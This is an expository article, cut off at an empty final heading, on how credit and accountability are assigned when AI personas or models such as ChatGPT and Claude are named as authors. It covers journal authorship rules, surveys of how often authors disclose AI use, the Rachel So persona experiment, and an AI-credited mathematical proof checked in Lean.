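# AI personas credited as authors: who gets the credit and who answers for the claims

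## What an author's name does, and what changes when the name belongs to an AI

An AI persona is a named character, with or without a face and biography, whose words come entirely or mostly from an AI model. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have put such names on scientific papers, books, news stories, advertisements and courses in spiritual healing. Some did it openly, some as an experiment or a hoax, and some to pass the character off as a real person. In each case someone or something received credit, which is public recognition for contributing to a work. It was often much less clear who was accountable, meaning who had the duty and the ability to explain the work, correct it and bear the consequences. Lawyers call that duty liability when a court or regulator can enforce it.

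### Four jobs of a byline

A byline names a work's author. It gives credit, identifies who must answer for the work, indicates who owns it, and helps readers judge how far to trust it. When one person thinks up, writes and signs a text, all four functions apply to that person, so there is little reason to distinguish them.

Credit is worth money, especially in science, where publications bring jobs and grants. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, attaches a duty to that credit by requiring every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. One of them, the corresponding author, should also stay available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data, which is much of what accountability involves.

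A name also anchors ownership, as Klenk notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a name printed on a work in the usual manner is enough for the law to presume that its bearer is the author and may sue over copying. (Text that an AI wrote fits this scheme badly, since US copyright protects only human authorship.)

Readers' trust depends on what they assume about the person behind the name. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students a message about taking care of each other. It disclosed in tiny type at the bottom that the text was "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT." Students objected immediately, and the university apologized and opened an ethics investigation. *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate* (Anderson, 2026) quotes one senior who didn't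 dispute the facts in the email but was offended that the administrators couldn't be bothered to reflect on the matter themselves. Anderson, an English professor with a book on ghostwriting, concludes that readers still want the words to come from the mind of the person on the byline.

In *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) argue that credit and accountability must go to the same person. Large research teams complicate this, because no single member can vouch for everything. The group therefore holds each author accountable for their own contribution and expects at least some authors to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. A 2024 review of nearly 150 leading US research universities found that only 42% explicitly linked authorship credit with accountability, according to the Annenberg Public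 Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026).

### Ghostwriters, pen names and house names

The four jobs were separated long before AI. In ghostwriting, one person is paid to write under another's name. Anderson traces the word to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper story about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. The client takes the credit and the ownership, but sometimes puts the blame on the ghostwriter. Kristi Noem, the former US secretary of homeland security, blamed hers for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un.

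A pen name hides who the author is and changes little else. Mary Ann Evans wrote her novels as George Eliot, but they were still hers. Under the Berne Convention, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1978), the publisher named on a pseudonymous work is treated as the author's representative and can enforce the author's rights until the author comes forward. This doesn't help a reader with a complaint, since the provision covers rights and not duties, but the idea is useful for AI bylines too. If the author's name doesn't identify anyone, readers can look for the publisher.

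House names go further, because a company owns the name and hires people to write under it. The Stratemeyer Syndicate, which produced children's series, put "Carolyn Keene" on the Nancy Drew mysteries. Mildred Wirt Benson wrote 23 of the first 30, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *Nancy Drew and Friends*. She received a flat $125 per book, signed away the rights and had to keep quiet about being Keene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Real-Life Heroine Who Wrote Nancy Drew*. She did so until a 1980 lawsuit between the syndicate and its publisher. Other writers used the name too, including Leslie McFarlane, the original author of the Hardy Boys books, who wrote four volumes of another series as Carolyn Keene.

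Carolyn Keene is probably the closest precedent for an AI persona. Her identity was invented, several people wrote her books, and a company decided what to publish under her name. Benson, one of those writers, lost recognition and royalties under this arrangement. It did very little harm to readers, because people don't consult Nancy Drew mysteries for facts.

### The cat who coauthored a physics paper

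A nonhuman name can be harmless even on a factual work. In 1975 Jack Hetherington, a physicist at Michigan State University, wrote a paper proposing a model of how atoms in solid helium-3 exchange their spins. A colleague warned him that *Physical Review Letters* would send it back because it used "we" throughout but had only one author. Hetherington called the journal, as he recounts in Physics Today's *Cat Tales Reveal Footnotes to History that Give One Pause* (1997), and learned that the editors would change every "we" to "I." He didn't want that, and he didn't want to rewrite the paper, which was already typed. So he asked the secretary to add the family's Siamese cat, Chester, to the title page as second author, under the name F.D.C. Willard. The initials stood for Felis Domesticus Chester, and Willard was the name of Chester's father.

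The paper passed peer review and appeared on November 24, 1975. Other researchers have cited it more than 50 times, according to Live Science's *The Author of This Physics Paper Is 7 Years Old*. The secret came out when a visitor asked for Hetherington, heard that he was unavailable, and asked to talk with Willard instead, which made everyone laugh. Hetherington signed a few reprints and added an inked paw print. Most colleagues enjoyed the joke, though one or two found it disrespectful, and one colleague, an editor, did not seem amused.

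The plainly false byline did little damage, partly because the person most likely to lose by it was Hetherington himself. Futility Closet's *Cat as Coauthor* (2005) reproduces remarks in which he observed that physicists earn their pay partly by the number of papers they publish, and that a second author dilutes the effect on one's reputation. He also admitted to thinking of the publicity. The only distortion on record is a tiny one in a statistic for the administration, in which the department's chairman counted Willard among its published authors. Hetherington remained accountable because adding the cat removed no human from the byline, and he had done the physics, signed the paper and worked in the building.

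Willard's second publication is a less innocent precedent. In September 1980 the French magazine *La Recherche* ran a popular article on solid helium-3 with the cat as sole author. According to Hetherington's letter in *Physics Today*, some of his collaborators had written it but quarreled so much over the presentation that none of them wanted their own name on it, so they used the cat's. The stakes were low, and the joke was already spreading among physicists. Still, these scientists used a nonhuman name to publish something none of them would answer for, and AI names cause trouble when they are used the same way.

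### Who stands behind an AI persona

One man was behind the name F.D.C. Willard, but an AI byline can have several companies behind it, so describing it takes three terms. The model is the trained system that generates the text. The persona is the character whose name appears. The operator is the person or company that runs the persona and decides what is published under its name. One model can generate text for thousands of personas, and an operator can move a persona to a different model without readers noticing. The terms overlap for names like ChatGPT and Claude, because the developer itself presents the product as a named character. Readers who see "ChatGPT" on a paper can't tell from the name who typed the request.

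According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), an accountable author can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. A current AI system can imitate the first two fairly well, and with the right access it can correct an article. But it can't bear the consequences, because it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether AI deserves the title of author. In Klenk's survey of the debate, some deny it the title because it lacks intention and understanding, some call the output "authorless works," and some propose coauthorship between user and system. These positions differ mainly over credit, and under any of them people will still have to answer for the claims.

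Which people answer for an AI persona's claims depends on what each of them can know and change. Suppose a persona with the title of doctor recommends a supplement in a sponsored video. Four parties contribute to that claim.

| Party | What it can know | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (built the model) | How the model tends to go wrong; seldom what one particular persona has published | The model's behavior for all customers; an operator's access to it |
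| Operator (runs the persona) | Whether the doctor exists, what instructions the persona runs on, whether anyone checked the claim | The claim, the biography and the disclosure |
| Publisher or advertiser | Who supplied the material; for an advertiser, what evidence supports the product | Whether to run the piece, retract it or print a correction |
| Platform (hosts the post) | Which account posted it, how far it spread, who complained | Visibility: it can label, demote or remove the post, but not repair it |

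The operator knows the most and is often the hardest party to find. *AICID* (2026), a proposal to give AI authors their own identifiers, argues that in science there is "no traceable chain of accountability" unless a record links the AI author to the human operator who deployed it. An editor cannot even tell from the publication data whether the author is a person. When the chain is long, each party can shift responsibility to the next. The chain can be shorter outside science, where a news site that runs its own AI reporter is both operator and publisher.

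Blame can also fall on someone who had little say. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The nearest human is held responsible, regardless of how much control they had.

### Three forms of AI credit

The most straightforward practice is to name the AI openly. An AI news agent called Walter has published thousands of articles for an Alaska news outlet since launching earlier in 2026. Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) features Nathaniel Herz, a local editor at the Anchorage Press who interviewed Walter. One of the outlet's stories is about a man ticketed by troopers for killing a bull moose out of season. A wrong detail in a story like this could hurt the person it describes. An honest byline tells him that a machine wrote the story, but he would still need to know whom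 to call about an error.

Other operators present an AI persona as human. "Dr." Aria Bloom was a fictional reporter with a fictional doctorate. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the media writer Alberto Puliafito, who says the character has since lost the title and become an "AI Research Agent." The new label is more truthful, but Puliafito complains that "nobody in the room has a name on the door," because the label came without a responsible human.

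The third form is a human name on text that an AI wrote, with widely varying human involvement. At one end, the Financial Times appended a note to an article by a Harvard professor who had broken its rules by using AI to condense his own work. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, doubts that such a rule makes sense, and he has a point on accountability, because the professor knew what he meant and could defend it. That is harder to assume at Quartz, a business news site where a single byline accounted for more than 50 stories a day, according to Waugh (2026) in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*. Nobody can report, or even carefully check, that many. *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a European journalist who had to apologize for AI-fabricated quotations. Some were attributed to the article's own writer,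 who found little accountability in blaming a chatbot. At the other end, *AICID* mentions an AI-generated article that appeared under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge.

Signing AI text can put the signer at a disadvantage. Klenk reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI can still be fully blamed when the result is bad but deserve less praise when it is good. Reporters at The Sacramento Bee seem to have seen this problem. According to Fast Company Middle East, they objected to having their bylines on content written primarily by AI. The same imbalance gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to tell colleagues about their AI use for fear of looking lazy or careless.

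Disclosure, a statement by the people behind a work that they used AI and how, addresses only part of this. Ye gives an example from peer review. One reviewer forms an opinion of a paper and has AI polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model generated and cannot explain them when the paper's authors push back. Both might truthfully tick the same box on a disclosure form, but no person understands the judgment in the second review and stands behind it. Ye calls this "unowned judgment."

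### Five questions for every case

A label or a disclosure therefore cannot settle a case alone. Five questions bring out the rest.

1. **What did the credit say?** The wording matters, down to a "Dr." or a "with."
2. **Was it true?** Falsehood and harm are separate matters, as Willard's first paper illustrates.
3. **Who checked the claims?** Somebody may have read every line before publication, or nobody may have.
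4. **Who could be reached?** A reader, a patient or a person in the story needs a human or a company that will reply and has the power to fix the error.
5. **Which rule applied?** It may be a journal's policy, an advertising statute, a platform's terms or the ordinary law of liability, which courts have begun applying to companies whose chatbots mislead customers. For some personas there was no specific rule when they appeared.

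## ChatGPT as coauthor of scientific papers, and the rule that journals adopted

Researchers began naming ChatGPT as an author within weeks of its release. Journals responded by barring AI from authorship and requiring authors who use AI to disclose it. Most journals now enforce the ban, but authors follow the disclosure requirement much less reliably.

### The first AI bylines

In January 2023, Stokel-Walker's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* counted at least four papers and preprints that credited an AI as an author (preprints are papers posted online before peer review). Three credited ChatGPT, and one credited GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

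One was a preprint about ChatGPT's performance on the US Medical Licensing Exam, posted in December 2022 on the medical server medRxiv. It listed ChatGPT as one of its 12 authors. Jack Po, chief executive of Ansible Health, where part of the team worked, defended the credit in Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT Makes History as First AI Coauthor on a Scientific Paper* (2023), saying it had "contributed intellectually" to the paper. When a journal published the study in February 2023 as *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), the byline had 11 names, all human. The team's opinion of ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed. In the publisher's announcement of that version, which Medical Xpress reproduced as *ChatGPT can (almost) pass the US Medical Licensing Exam* (2023), Tiffany Kung said they had treated ChatGPT "much like a colleague" and asked it for counterpoints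 to their drafts.

The second case was an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* by Siobhan O'Connor, a health-technology researcher at the University of Manchester, and ChatGPT. The journal's editor-in-chief told Stokel-Walker that the credit was an oversight, because editorials go through a different system from research papers. A February correction, whose text appears in iLovePhD's *Correction*, left O'Connor as the sole author and instead acknowledged ChatGPT for "a substantial contribution to the writing of the paper."

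Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, deliberately credited ChatGPT as a coauthor. His article in *Oncoscience* applied Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, to taking rapamycin, a drug that has extended the lives of laboratory animals. ChatGPT produced most of the text from a single prompt. When Zhavoronkov asked it about coauthorship, it generated several arguments against being listed. He listed it anyway, to set a precedent, and checked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not object. The article also states that its authors have no conflicts of interest, which ChatGPT could not declare for itself. The published text still includes a note defending the credit.

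The GPT-3 paper came first, in June 2022, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a neurobiologist in Gothenburg, had the model write a paper about itself and submitted it to a journal with GPT-3 as first author. In *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, she describes filling in the submission form. It required a surname, so she typed "None," and a phone number and email address, so she gave her own and her adviser's. When it asked whether all the authors consented to publication, she put the question to GPT-3, which returned "Yes." One journal rejected the paper after review, and a second accepted it, with GPT-3 as an author, once she had revised it. A later case study, *Does GPT-3 qualify as a co-author of a scientific paper* (Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson, 2023), had GPT-3 write a review on sleep deprivation and tested the model against the usual criteria for authorship,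 but it names only the two humans as authors.

### How the journals responded

In January 2023, *Nature* and its sister journals announced that they would accept no language model as a credited author and that researchers who used one should document it in the methods or acknowledgments. *Science* went further that month, barring AI-generated text altogether and treating violations as scientific misconduct. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, reasoned that authors certify their work as original and that text from ChatGPT is plagiarized from ChatGPT. The JAMA medical journals discouraged AI-generated text but let authors use it if they reported it, according to NIEHS, a US government research institute.

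Hufton (2023), in *No artificial intelligence authors, for now*, explains that the run of AI bylines prompted the publisher Elsevier to follow in February. The "for now" in his title resembles the wording of *Nature*'s standing policy, under which language models "do not currently satisfy" the authorship criteria. Some academics wanted to admit AI authors at once. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* places the philosophers Jenkins and Lin, who would credit an AI for a substantial contribution, at one end of the debate and Thorp at the other. Most of the field took a position between them, allowing AI as a tool whose use authors must disclose.

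The bodies that set standards for many journals gave two kinds of reason why AI tools cannot be authors, one about responsibility and the other about law. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and disputes, holds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) points out that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person. The Geological Society of America's *Authorship and Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* adds that an AI cannot sign a copyright agreement or declare a conflict of interest. Steinn Sigurdsson, scientific director of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, told Stokel-Walker that a software tool cannot be an author, in part because it cannot consent to the site's terms of use or grant the right to distribute a paper.

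In the same article, Richard Sever, a cofounder of medRxiv, distinguished the formal role of author on a scholarly paper, which carries legal responsibilities, from the everyday sense of an author as whoever wrote the document. ChatGPT was an author of the *Oncoscience* article in the everyday sense, which is consistent with the journals' rule. The rule also can't bind people who publish outside the journals, as happened later with Project Rachel and the mathematics papers signed by Anthropic's Claude.

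### Where an AI fails the four criteria

Most of these policies rely on the four authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must meet all four.

The first is a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data. An AI can meet this criterion. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, pointed out that researchers were already asking AI for objections to their arguments and for rebuttals to those objections, work that would earn a person coauthorship at some reputable journals. The AI research agents of 2026 can also form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. It is now hard to maintain the early doubt, cited in *Can ChatGPT be your coauthor?*, that a chatbot's contributions are "merely borrowed ideas" from the internet.

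The second criterion is drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content. ChatGPT drafted most of Zhavoronkov's article, so an AI meets this criterion too. It is harder to say whether a human who didn't draft the work does. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares a researcher who has a language model do the writing to a senior author. It concludes that the researcher is a legitimate author under the criteria accepted in many fields, and that anyone who finds this unacceptable will have to rewrite the criteria.

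Third, an author must give final approval of the version to be published. WAME holds that a chatbot cannot do so, although a model can easily produce a "Yes", as GPT-3 did. Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson asked for GPT-3's consent with the model's "temperature" set to 0.7. At that setting it picks its words partly at random, so the same question might have produced a no on another try. Zhavoronkov got arguments against and published anyway. If the people running the model can ask again or ignore the answer, a journal can't learn anything from a yes.

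The fourth criterion requires authors to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are "appropriately investigated and resolved." ICMJE also expects authors to know which coauthor is responsible for which part. An AI fails this criterion most clearly. If a reader finds an impossible number in a table a year after publication, an AI agent might trace the error if somebody gave it the files and told it to look, but that person is the accountable party. The agent still can't bear the consequences if the number turns out to be invented.

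An AI therefore passes the two tests of work but not the two tests of standing. Better models alone won't change that, because the AI doesn't fail for lack of skill.

### The 2026 text

ICMJE first issued a statement on AI in 2023, and in January 2026 it gave the subject its own section, Section V, with parts for authors, reviewers and editors. In the part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE says AI tools should not be listed as authors because they "cannot be responsible for the ..." The next sentence begins "Therefore, humans are responsible," which doesn't strictly follow, because it could be that nobody is responsible. ICMJE rules that out through its fourth criterion, which makes every author accept the responsibility in advance.

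Authors must describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods. Authors should review and edit the output, make sure it contains no plagiarism, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, they should also name the tool and its purpose.

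Under the same section, failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct. Thorp's 2023 policy, by contrast, made any use of AI text an offense.

Reviewers must also disclose any use of AI and protect the manuscript's confidentiality. Editors are responsible for the accuracy of material that journals generate with AI, such as podcasts and patient summaries. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* treats spell-checking as generally acceptable but leaves editors to judge AI-generated content "in the context of the work," which gives them wide discretion. It also warns that authors may conceal AI use even when asked.

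### Does the accountability argument hold?

Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but objects that many human authors on large teams can't either. Some sciences rely on computer models that grew over many years in ways nobody can now reconstruct. Requiring every author to answer for everything in a paper would exclude many people whom medical journals now credit.

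One reply is that ICMJE asks less of authors than this. They must ensure that questions are investigated and resolved, which they can do without knowing every answer themselves. Levy thinks this reading is too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could satisfy it. But the coordinator would fail the first criterion, and an author must meet all four. Gert Helgesson and William Bülow responded to Levy along similar lines, according to The Ethics Blog of Uppsala University, arguing that responsibility, realistically interpreted, is a reasonable requirement and that an AI cannot meet it.

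Levy offers three options. Journals could drop accountability and admit AI authors. They could enforce it strictly and demote many humans to "authorship-lite." Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution. He calls the third option the least disruptive, and it still excludes AI, which cannot take responsibility even for its own part. His objection is therefore much stronger against requiring authors to answer for "all aspects of the work" than against the ban on AI authors.

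Journals do print the names of researchers who died before publication, although the dead can neither approve a final version nor answer a letter, so journals evidently make exceptions to the third and fourth criteria. They make them for people who, unlike an AI, had a duty to answer for the work when they did it, and whose surviving coauthors can usually say what they contributed. Investigators can still find that a dead scientist committed fraud, which can lead journals to retract that scientist's earlier papers.

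The objection that the rule hides a real contribution is stronger. ChatGPT wrote most of the *Oncoscience* article, and a byline with only Zhavoronkov's name would have suggested otherwise. Naming the AI also removes any suspicion that the humans are passing off its text as their own. The early policies were not entirely coherent either. Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors* notes the tension between calling AI a mere tool, like a word processor, and treating the use of its text as misconduct.

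A good disclosure resolves most of this, because it can identify the version of ChatGPT, the instructions it was given and the paragraphs it wrote, which a name in the byline can't. But this works only if authors disclose, and it doesn't resolve the case in which the AI did nearly everything. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, call this the "no eligible authors" problem, because the AI cannot be an author and the humans have done too little to qualify. They propose requiring more of the humans from the start. If it is too late for that, somebody could qualify by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing the experiments. They admit that this is less than ideal, and it is odd to add work to a finished study so that someone may sign it, but an audit would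 at least give the signer a basis for answering questions.

Resnik and colleagues base the ban on moral responsibility. In their view, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty regarding it, and are a moral agent, a being that understands its obligations and is internally motivated to meet them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but is not to blame for it, though the parent who should have been watching may be. They argue that an AI agent is in a similar position to the child because it causes things to happen, but there is too little evidence that it has the consciousness, self-awareness or moral emotions that they believe moral agency requires.

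They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this and that some set a lower standard. *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, from a group of bioethics editors, concedes that the argument can look like "sheer stipulation," since it reserves authorship for members of the moral community however good an AI's work is. Resnik and colleagues also accept that AI might become a moral agent one day, but they reply that an eight-year-old who will probably be an adult in ten years still cannot vote today.

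The ban has a less controversial justification that doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A journal needs someone who can be reached and who stands to lose something if the paper is false, and a chatbot doesn't meet that requirement. The law might eventually change that by making AI systems legal persons, as it did with corporations. Resnik and colleagues doubt that this would happen quickly, or that it would make an AI a scientist. Corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years and can own patents, but patent law still doesn't recognize them as inventors.

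When an AI is not listed as an author, the human authors take on its responsibilities, which the review divides into three duties. The first is to supervise the AI agent as they would a graduate student, expecting mistakes and staying involved at each stage. The second is to disclose what the agent did, including its name and version. The third is to remain accountable after publication, which includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

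This third duty is stricter than the one scientists have for their human staff, since a lab head does not usually take the full blame for a student's fraud. Resnik and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that, unlike a student, an AI cannot be blamed, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, without proof of intent, and the three argue that publishing AI output without reviewing it is reckless. They know of no precedent for charging a scientist with misconduct that an AI committed.

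### Do authors disclose?

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, reports that he checked by hand every new submission in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from September 14 to 18, 2026. For each of the 152 papers, which had about 300 authors in total, he recorded whether it had a statement about AI and what the statement covered.

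| AI statement | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |

Not all 85 papers without a statement broke the rule, since some of their authors surely used no AI and saw no reason to mention it. But readers can't tell which ones, and De Bie thinks the 53 papers reporting AI mathematics probably understate the real number. He asked every paper's authors to disclose their AI use or state that there was none. When he published the count, he had received 33 replies, a few of them AI-generated, and several authors had promised to add a statement. One week in two fields is a small sample, but in more than a third of the papers the authors volunteered that AI had helped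 with the mathematics itself, so the stigma can't be overwhelming.

The figures from medicine are far lower. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters, one on the JAMA Network journals and one on the BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts. At the JAMA journals, 68% of the disclosures mentioned correcting or refining language. The summary describes these figures as likely underreported, and they aren't directly comparable with De Bie's because the fields, dates and methods differ.

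Keeping AI off the byline achieves very little when the humans on it know no more about the paper than the referees do. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that required authors to disclose AI use. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls the policy so vague that it was "effectively useless." Authors who broke it rarely faced any discipline. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another submission was written entirely by language models, and its authors admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past human referees.

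A careful disclosure can make up some of that difference. De Bie recommends naming the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it explored, proved or checked. Some of the mathematicians he contacted refuse to identify their model. Zhou (2026), a physicist in Beijing, argues in *Co-Authoring with AI* that journals should require full, unedited transcripts. He published his own and described how he corrected the AI's drafts. One draft described the mathematics of his field as continuous, when the standard systems are discrete. He thanks Google's Gemini in the acknowledgments as a "tireless virtual postdoc," but he is the only listed author.

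Springer has told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it will require AI statements in all new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors could then no longer leave the statement out, but they could still submit a false one.

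## Research signed by an AI: Project Rachel and Claude's mathematics

Outside the journals, anyone can post a paper online under an AI's name, and search engines will find it. In 2025 three researchers did this for an invented scholar, Rachel So, to see how academia would respond. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper under the name of its model Claude, which had solved a famous mathematical problem.

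### Rachel So, "AI scientist"

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) describe in *Project Rachel* how they built the persona. They chose a name that is an anagram of "e-scholar" and checked that no real researcher in the field was using it. They then set up a Google Scholar profile. For the persona's specialty, they chose the use of AI in academic writing and publishing, and avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where a false claim could hurt someone.

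At first, a Python script sent a topic to ScholarQA, a system that summarizes scientific literature, and turned the text and citations it returned into a formatted paper of about ten pages. Later the team switched to an agent running on Claude 4.5 that looked up references in the Semantic Scholar database. The team says both versions guarantee that every cited work exists, but a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. The team describes no step at which a person checked the finished text.

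Because journals and preprint servers prohibit AI authors, the team posted the papers on an ordinary web server. Google Scholar indexed them because it picks up any public PDF that looks like an academic paper. The first appeared on March 11, 2025. The team gives a count of 13 papers in its text but lists 16 titles through November.

Rachel So's papers drew a modest response from academia. On August 16 the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that she did not exist, and the team declined. Ten days later a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of the papers. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another as its top source for the query "policy for AI-generated content in academic journals." Monperrus and colleagues take the ranking as recognition that the work is uniquely valuable, but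 the query was nearly identical to the paper's title. The review invitation is more worrying, because a less scrupulous operator could have accepted it and used an AI to review other people's research under a false identity.

The disclosure was weaker than the team suggests. Every paper carried a statement introducing Rachel So as "an AI scientist" who studies how AI affects research and academic publishing. That could just as well describe a woman who studies AI, and the statement names no operator. The label is also generous by the standard of King (2026), who in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reserves the term for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them, and notes that a language model that writes a research paper doesn't necessarily qualify. King's own robot, Adam, did all of this with yeast genes in the 2000s, and the papers about it appeared under human names.

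Readers who saw only the Google Scholar profile or a citation had even fewer signs that Rachel So was an AI. The team thinks the student who cited Rachel So probably didn't know, and it chose not to tell the *PeerJ* editor to avoid disturbing the experiment. It had considered the name "Rachel AI-Generated" but expected the stigma to reduce the persona's impact. The project therefore shows how academia treats an AI author that people probably mistake for a human, but not how it would treat one that people recognized as an AI.

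Monperrus and colleagues conclude that a working AI academic identity is feasible and that existing policies are inadequate for one. They want publishers to develop rules for AI authorship, with separate journals and preprint servers for AI research, and they condemn using AI as a hidden ghostwriter. For their own paper they followed the existing rule. The three signed it, each with the word "Human" in a footnote, disclosed that Claude 4.5 had drafted parts of it, and took full responsibility. They also repeatedly cite a paper by Rachel So, their own persona, as their source on publishers' policies, but readers have to check the reference list to notice this.

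### A theorem by "Claude, Anthropic"

Rachel So's papers mostly reviewed other people's work, whereas Claude's paper contains a new result. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the result for a general audience. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, as a rotation does in a plane. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator has at least one invariant line through the origin. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, it asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

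On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper proving that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The construction starts from operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send everything to zero if applied often enough. It extends them to larger and larger spaces, linking copies of the same block by small perturbations, and takes the limit. Assuming that an invariant subspace exists then leads to a contradiction.

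The problem has a history of human errors. At a congress in Santiago de Compostela in January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Within days other mathematicians found a gap that the two could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published the useful part without claiming to have solved the problem. Mathematicians answer for their claims in this way, and for Gallardo and Cowen it was a very public embarrassment.

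Claude's byline reads "Claude, Anthropic," like a researcher's name followed by an employer. According to a note at the end of the paper, an internal research version of Claude obtained the proof on November 14, and Anthropic researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The credit is truthful as far as outsiders can tell, but it is less precise than it looks because, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), Anthropic has not disclosed which model it was. The case also resembles the "no eligible authors" problem from the previous section, because the people who checked the proof may have contributed too little to sign it themselves.

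The paper did not need a journal's approval to be made public. Anthropic posted it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it also appears on Hexagon, a repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Hexagon screens submissions but does not peer-review them, and it does not vouch for the correctness of the works it accepts.

Anthropic has also divided the credit in other ways. In November its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The Associated Press story *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits him in its headline and presents Claude as the tool that helped him. Anthropic describes an earlier paper on the same problem as Claude's, and says that two of its mathematicians validated it and wrote an informal note restating the proof for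 experts. Readers can't tell from such credits alone how much more the model did in one case than in another.

### What the proof checker did

Readers of a long proof normally trust that the authors and referees checked it carefully. Claude's paper came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's Lean version leaves no step unproved and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Two other checking programs also accepted the main theorems.

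Outsiders could repeat this without permission. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof from its source files on a separate computer and ran it through three checkers, each written in a different programming language, and all three accepted it. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions and theorems, most of them from existing libraries, and the audit found no hidden assumptions among them.

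One of a byline's four purposes is to help readers judge how far to trust a work, and here they can rely mostly on the checker for that. The result doesn't depend on Claude's honesty or on how carefully Anthropic's staff read the paper. Few other fields can do this, because a computer can't check in the same way whether a drug trial took place or whether a troopers' report names the right man.

### What it left to people

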